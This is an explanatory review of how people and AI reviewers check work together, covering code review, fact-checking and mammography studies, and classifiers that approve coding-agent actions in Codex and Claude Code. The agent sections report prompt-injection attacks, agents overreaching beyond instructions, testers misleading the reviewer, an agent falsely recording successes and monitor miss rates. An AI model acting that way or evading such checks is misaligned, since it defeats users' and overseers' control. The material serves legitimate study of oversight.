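When a case reaches a person, the screen usually shows the AI reviewer's opinion beside the work. This opinion may be only a verdict, a list of comments, a percentage, or several paragraphs of reasoning with quotations. Experiments in code review, fact-checking and medicine have measured how these displays change what people notice and decide.

### Code reviews that start from an AI's comments

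The most direct experiment on software is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), from the GPT-4 era. In it, 29 developers with professional experience carried out 72 reviews of 12 small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs. Most were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code, and the rest were bugs, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16.

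In 24 of the reviews, developers worked without help. In another 24, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the remaining 24, they started from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but told participants it was automatic, to imitate a much better tool.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
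|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews pooled | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Their reviews were longer than those of developers working alone but contained no more of the planted issues. GPT-4's comments already covered 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added few. Developers working alone found half of the planted issues. Adding GPT-4's findings to theirs would have raised the total to about 71% if the two groups of misses were unrelated, but the realistic figure is lower because people and AI reviewers tend to miss the same things. Two outside developers also rated GPT-4's extra issues as less serious, at an average of 1.6 on a three-point severity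 scale, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues.

With GPT-4's help, the developers together commented on 371 different lines, down from 484, because their comments overlapped more. Each developer still commented on about as many lines as without it, so a single reviewer may look as thorough as before. But if two reviewers start from the same AI comments, the second is less likely to catch what the first one missed.

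Developers with an AI review took longer, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found a similar effect in a randomised workplace trial, where reviewers who saw AI-written patches responding to their own comments spent 5.5% longer on each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the patch too. The extra time disappeared when the team collapsed the patch but let reviewers open it.

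The experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference to whether reviewers found the planted issues. Based on the standard error in Tufano and colleagues' model, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding one without the experiment detecting it. The 89% may also overstate how readily people accept AI comments at work, since leaving a comment in place took no effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* examined public projects, where somebody had to change the code to accept a suggestion, and found that most AI suggestions were never adopted.

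Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model, and in 2026 Kamalı and colleagues were still calling for studies that compare human-only, AI-only and combined review. A current AI reviewer would probably report more of the planted issues, so the results for the complete review may now be the better guide. They suggest that people keep correct comments and still spend as long on the review. But the complete review left no planted issues to find, so these results cannot show whether people catch the few defects that a strong AI reviewer misses.

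### Fact-checking with uncertain cases sent to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested routing and display together at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

The AI reviewer was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Online workers with no special skill in fact-checking also judged the sentences, with an average of five or six workers per sentence.

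The AI reviewer was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the people's majority vote was right on 80.6%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the people's vote decided every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower and the AI decided the rest.

The threshold sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That is about 30 more right answers, which raises accuracy across all the sentences by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

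At the workers' average pace of about 25 sentences an hour, judging the 280 sentences would take some 61 hours, or two hours for each of the 30 additional right answers. The AI was also wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone, so even people who made no mistakes on the 280 could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

### Ten displays for the same sentences

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI reviewer could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten conditions with about 72 people in each. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence, or a debate in which it argued for both answers.

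The table shows individual people's accuracy in three conditions, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. The figure of about 45% can be calculated from the other two in its row.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

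Only showing people search results and quotations reliably raised their overall accuracy. This display helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the addition caused errors people would otherwise have avoided. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. It is the commission form of automation bias.

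A verdict shown with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. This is surprising because the display described even 65% as low confidence, so every verdict in this set should have been labeled that way. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference.

Debate made no measurable difference either. People who read it were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people with no help. They did not over-rely on the AI, perhaps because they ignored it. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better version might help more.

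Which display is best depends on how often the AI is right about the items people see. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations raised people's accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, adding them helps only if the AI is right on more than about 74% of the items, and it was right on 60.5% of the routed sentences. In an advisory design, where people also see the easy items, a verdict could raise their average accuracy, and Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat quotations at higher confidence. But across all the sentences, people with AI help still did worse than the AI alone.

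To measure the combined effect, the researchers collected more judgments from people who saw the search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The quotations may not explain the whole increase, because this round was open to people who had taken part before, and some of them had probably improved with practice.

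In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing to them without any AI help gave 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence cut the odds of a right answer by about 27%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the less accurate workers may also have dropped out between rounds. Either way, a display that helps new reviewers can make skilled ones less accurate, so a team would have to test it again as its reviewers improve.

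### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

Specialists can also follow wrong verdicts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI. These ratings were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

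| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and the radiologists read no images without the AI, so it cannot show how many of the 12 images they would have rated correctly by themselves. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, cautions that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The radiologists had some reason to trust it after ten correct ratings in a row, but it was then wrong on 30% of the images, so they also had many chances to become suspicious.

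AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

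Eye tracking showed only slight changes in how the readers looked at the missed cancers. They made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why their detections fell by nearly half. The readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. They also correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had falsely marked, compared with 21% unaided. Fewer detections and fewer wrongful recalls together suggest that the AI raised the readers' threshold for recalling a patient, as an approval can.

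Narrowing the search can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the study had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that reading took about 30 seconds with or without the AI. The two results are compatible because the Nottingham team had chosen cases on which the AI was often wrong. When the AI's marks are mostly right, they help people focus on the places that matter, but people do worse in the cases where the AI marks nothing.

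The same trade-off applies to code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a display that highlights regions of AI-written changes based on the kinds of concern human reviewers act on. If reviewers treat the unmarked regions as cleared, a bug there will be harder to find than if nothing had been highlighted.

Experience sometimes protects people from accepting an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. However, each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, and the very experienced radiologists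 in the mammography experiment were often misled.

People may even distrust an AI more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

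### Experts who judged before seeing the AI's score

All those second readers saw an opinion before forming their own. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reversed the order. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, using a five-point scale. They then saw an AI reviewer's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these errors.

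The experts clearly disagreed with the planted errors in 44% of cases, and with correct AI scores in 10%. Detection of the planted errors rose from 29% when the gap was two points to 55% when it was four. But the experts revised only 21% of their own scores after a planted error and 17% after a correct AI score.

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without revising their own, which is the right response if their own score was already sound. Planted errors misled the experts in at most 21% of cases, even if every revision after an error is counted as following the AI. The experts openly objected to fewer than half of the errors, so committing to a score first seems to have protected them from errors they did not notice.

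The same reluctance can keep people from benefiting when the AI reviewer is right. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, but the AI reviewer caught the mistake. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's opinion. However, the reference scores were partly based on the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used references based on the experts' blind scores instead, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the gain could also come from scoring the videos a second time, since no group rescored them without the AI.

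### Displays that raised confidence but not accuracy

An agent's work may involve dozens of steps, so people need a way to inspect how it reached its result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its actions in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

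In the first study, participants used the ordinary record of steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers next compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between summaries, so some of the gap may be because some tasks were easier.

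In the final study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked a specification to the full record. With the new display, participants took 221 seconds per task instead of 233, and their confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. They judged 77% of answers correctly instead of 73%, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

The reported averages imply that those two judgments were about correct answers that people using the ordinary display had rejected. The new display did not help participants find errors, since they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 with the new display and 3.64 with the ordinary one. Green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to the higher confidence, since the new display showed one whenever the agent had recorded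 a success, even falsely. A team that asked its reviewers whether the new display helped would have received a misleading answer.

### The price of each safeguard

A general warning is the easiest safeguard to add, but it seems to do little. Jain and colleagues warned people in several places that the AI could be wrong, and those who saw its reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. A bonus equal to an hour's pay for accurate work did not prevent this either. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners and found that labelling code as AI-generated made them look at the same code for up to 60% longer. They did not scan it in finer detail, and the researchers did not measure whether they found more faults.

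Having people judge a change before they see the AI's verdict has better support. It preserves what they would have found alone, and Tufano and colleagues recommend it for code review, though they concede that it saves no time. In the example of 1,000 changes, reading each of the 135 flagged changes unaided for 20 minutes takes 45 hours, not counting the time to compare findings with the AI's. People who have already committed to a judgment may also ignore good advice, as the low revision rate in the teaching-video study suggests. A team could limit the practice to changes where a defect would do serious harm. In a filter design, the person already knows that the AI reviewer flagged the item, so the team can hide only the location of the suspected problem and the reason for the flag.

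Showing evidence without a conclusion takes less effort from people, since the AI still does the searching, but they make less use of the AI when it is right. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, people in the fact-checking study were right 79% of the time with quotations alone and 86% with the reasoning and verdict. Jain and colleagues do not report how long each display took to read. For a code change, the equivalent might be showing a failing test or the two lines that conflict, without stating that the change is defective. The AI still chooses the evidence, and one participant in the Grunde-McLaughlin studies complained that citations push people along the agent's own path and leave other sources unchecked.

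Collapsing the AI's opinion until someone asks for it removed the extra reviewing time in the trial of AI-written patches, but a person who never opens the opinion gets no help from it.

Stating what the AI did not check addresses the omissions that misled people in the aquarium task. A line reading "youth price not found, estimated" would have shown all six participants the problem. Participants in the second study praised the lists of assumptions, and one said that only the specification showed what the agent had failed to find. Participants also took longer with the specification, at 525 seconds per task compared with about 390 for the other summaries. No experiment here has separately measured how such statements affect accuracy, and an agent can list only the gaps it has recognised.

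For code review, a team could generate the statement from a log of the files the AI opened and the commands it ran, instead of relying on the AI's account of its own work. The team could then see, for example, that the reviewer never ran the code, but would learn much less about whether it understood what it read. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers nearly always opened the right file but often failed to identify the bug in it.

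## Systems that send people only part of the work

How a case looks on the screen matters only if a person sees it, and in some widely used systems people see few cases. Two coding agents now use a separate model to approve most of the actions that users once had to approve. Breast screening is an older and better documented comparison, because researchers can find out later which women had cancer.

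### Codex Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. Until April 2026, users either approved each action beyond those limits or switched the limits off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that the constant approval requests made Codex less safe. Some users removed the sandbox, some approved commands they did not understand, and a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI had written standing permissions broad enough to cover almost any program.

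Auto-review hands these approvals to a separate model. The product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, describes the sequence:

1. Codex needs to do something the sandbox forbids, and requests approval.
2. The reviewer model receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their results, and the exact action proposed. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning.
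3. If the reviewer approves, the action runs.
4. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a materially safer way or else stop and ask the user.
5. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent.

The user can override a refusal, which allows one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse some kinds of action.

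Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot from OpenAI's own use.

| Agent actions in the snapshot | Number |
|---|---:|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Allowed by the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Sent to the reviewer model | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or whether the seven refusals were right. It also does not cover harm done inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not see.

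Dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's traffic to measure recall, so the company used test sets that include many synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection attack, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take over the agent. That rate falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

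The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, so it rarely interrupts. However, the comparison was with requests that users had approved, and users approve nearly everything.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it. They add that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, a threat that requires other kinds of monitoring.

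### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's version is called auto mode. It began as a research preview in March 2026, and on August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code now also start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on other plans, unless settings specify otherwise.

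As in Codex, fixed rules come first and settle most actions without a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, partly because version control records the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. Anthropic found that including them made its classifier worse at catching agents that overreach. Without them, however, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail in a command came from. OpenAI's reviewer receives both the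 explanations and the results.

The check has two steps. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no result and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders that action with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Safe actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

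The reasoning step cuts wrong blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 safe actions, but it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Anthropic thus made the same choice as the builders of OpenAI's code reviewer, who gave up some recall to reduce noise. Here, wrong blocks would mostly have affected the agent, since it usually tries again after one instead of asking the user.

The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. Users know what they meant to authorise, so they would have had an advantage over the classifier in these cases, but the classifier approved the actions, so nobody asked the users. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every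 action.

The classifier has changed since then. In August, Anthropic reported that after it gave the classifier more context, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Neither figure estimates how often the classifier misses harmful actions in ordinary use.

Another outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, compared the two companies' products on prompt injection. Auto-review cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%, a reduction of about 70%. That is well short of the 99.3% recall in OpenAI's own test, so recall on one set of attacks may be a poor guide to recall on another. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only about 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test can't show how much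 the classifier adds. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

### When the user comes back

After the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it returns to manual approvals. In an unattended run, it stops instead, because there is nobody to ask.

The user may then have been away for hours. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Fewer prompts should mean less fatigue, but the user must also work out what the agent has been doing. Neither company has published data on how well people judge these late requests.

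Some users set their own limits on what the classifier may decide. At the payroll software company Gusto, where the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, one engineer checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Under both arrangements, the harm a mistake would do determines whether a person reviews an action, even when the classifier is confident. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these accounts illustrate how people use auto mode but don't show how well it usually works.

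### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested it. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

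Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious unrequested harm. If the monitoring flagged all the harmful sessions and enough harmless ones to reach 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. If it instead flagged a larger share of harmless sessions in manual mode, the reported gap would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic does not report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged.

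Users also choose their mode. If they follow the company's advice and keep manual approval for live systems, manual sessions will include more opportunities for serious damage. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would bias the comparison the other way by giving each session more chances to go wrong. The grader was an AI model and could miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier. The comparison is consistent with the experiment in which testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, but it does not show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

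### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which mammograms need the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning these marks on. For the highest-scoring 1% or so of examinations, their instructions were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

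*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the follow-up. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

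| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (healthy women recalled) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it had set out to do, but did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

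The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That is only 11 fewer, although screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Random assignment should have made the number of cancers in the two groups nearly equal. Standard screening might therefore have found some of the additional cancers in a later round, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but finding slow-growing cancers earlier raises this figure even if it prevents no interval cancers.

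In an earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted the cancers found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group and showed how strongly those cancers were concentrated by score.

| AI score | Radiologists per examination | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
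| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading examinations scored 1 to 7 for each cancer found. Leaving those examinations unread would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining reading and missed 6 of the 244 cancers, though the trial did not test this. There may also have been other cancers among them, because only one radiologist read each examination, knowing that its score was low.

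The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to demand more evidence before recalling a woman with a low score and less before recalling one with a high score, as signal detection theory recommends. Radiologists did not simply follow the AI, and of the 490 examinations in the highest-risk group in the safety analysis, they recalled 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. At least 28% of the 490 flags were therefore right, close to the 30% precision in the example of 1,000 code changes, and radiologists could still sort them without raising the false-alarm rate.

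The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't separate the effects of the score, the marks and the single reading. Lång and colleagues caution that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI as they learn that it is safe. The AI procedure found 20% more cancers in the safety analysis and 29% more in the full trial, so there was no sign of a decline in detection over 20 months.

### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

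In the German study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read every examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The AI tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared an alert, called the safety net, that appeared only if a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The other examinations carried no AI opinion.

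In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software that displayed the AI's results, so the study was not randomised. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women per 1,000 in the AI group.

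Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

The tag changed how some radiologists worked. The software offered a list of only "normal" examinations, for faster reading. Some radiologists read that list and then switched to their ordinary software for everything else, partly because it had a better zoom and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. Switching turned off the safety net for the examinations most likely to need it. The researchers had not expected this and had to replace their planned analysis with one that gives most weight to examinations about equally likely to end up in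 either group.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. The tag's own effect on speed is unknown, because images without suspicious features are probably quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not time reading in the ordinary software.

The study's counts allow a rough check of whether radiologists missed more cancers when an examination carried the tag, because the AI assessed every examination, including those in the control group.

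| Examinations the AI rated "normal" | AI software used | Ordinary software only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who used the AI software found cancers in these examinations at little more than half the rate of those who did not. They recalled slightly more women, so the tag does not seem to have made them less willing to recall. The gap in cancers found is borderline statistically significant. The tag may not have caused it, since a radiologist who noticed something odd might have switched from the AI software to the other software, which had a better zoom. If the tag caused the whole gap, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts.

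Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, reading would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Their paper has no data on interval cancers, so its results don't include the cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed.

### From mammograms to agent output

The four systems differ most in what happens to the items that the AI considers safe.

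| System | Items the AI considers safe | People who then check them | How misses come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | 713 of 720 requests | Nobody before the action runs | Someone notices the harm |
| Claude Code auto mode | Most actions it judges | Nobody before the action runs | Someone notices the harm, or monitoring flags the session |
| MASAI | Scores 1–9, 92% of examinations | One radiologist | Cancer diagnoses before the next screening round |
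| PRAIM | "Normal" tag, 57% of examinations | Two radiologists | Follow-up not yet reported in the paper |

MASAI's success therefore supports dropping a second human check when an AI rates an item as low risk, but not dropping the only human check, as the coding systems do for each action. The closest medical evidence on dropping the only check is the calculation in PRAIM and the six cancers among MASAI's low-scoring mammograms. Both are encouraging, but neither comes from a programme in which people had stopped reading low-risk mammograms.

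Code review is moving in the same direction. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers. The system follows the design of Meta's RADAR, and people still review the risky changes. A team that requires two human approvals could follow MASAI more closely by requiring one for low-risk changes and two for the rest.

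The safety net is probably the easiest idea to transfer to code review. A developer could review a change unaided and see the AI's strongest objections only after deciding to approve a change it had flagged. PRAIM suggests that people will accept many such alerts but will avoid the tool if it is less convenient than their usual one.

The benefits seen in cancer screening are unlikely to be the same size for agent output, because an attacker can adapt to get past a classifier and tumours do not adapt in this way. Thresholds for agent output are also likely to go out of date sooner than screening thresholds.

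Coding systems also lack an equivalent of the interval cancer. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and a registry records it even if nobody doubted the original reading, but a leaked password may never be traced to the action that exposed it. Without such follow-up, a better score on known cases can be misleading, because the system may not have improved on the missed ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share was essentially unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0% for the older version.

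Software teams can partly check the changes that no person read by tracking outcomes such as incidents and reverts (changes that someone later has to undo). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's aim as spending as little human time on review as possible without increasing either one. But these measures count only the defects that somebody notices, so a team that monitors its running software less closely may see fewer of them.

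## Audits and planted errors

To learn how many defects the AI reviewer and its human readers miss, a team has to check approved work it has no reason to doubt, or plant defects and count how many of them people find.

Routine review statistics are no substitute for audits and planted errors because they don't measure how many defects reviewers miss. In the example of 1,000 changes, a perfect reader would accept almost as many of the AI reviewer's approvals as a reader who checked nothing. Review records can also support opposite conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. That suggests stronger oversight, but the habituation data show approvals rising and comments falling, which suggests weaker oversight. In their comparison of independent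 review, agent-written changes get either more or less of it than human-written ones, depending on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

### What a random audit can show

In an audit, people fully check a random sample of approved items. Suppose they check 300 approved changes and find no defects. If 1% of approvals were defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 1%. In general, if all n items in the sample are sound, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is about 3 ÷ n. A limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 items.

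A 5% audit of the 865 approvals in the example covers 43 changes, so auditing 300 takes about seven batches of 1,000. Finding no defects in one batch's audit is weak evidence that the defect rate is low. If 1.2% of approved changes were defective and auditors caught 70% of the defects they sampled, about 70% of audits would still find none.

Defects that the auditors miss also affect the estimate. If the auditors find 70% of defects, the team should divide the observed rate by 0.7. Zero defects in 300 changes then supports an upper limit of 1.4% instead of 1%, and getting back to 1% takes about 430 changes, or ten batches.

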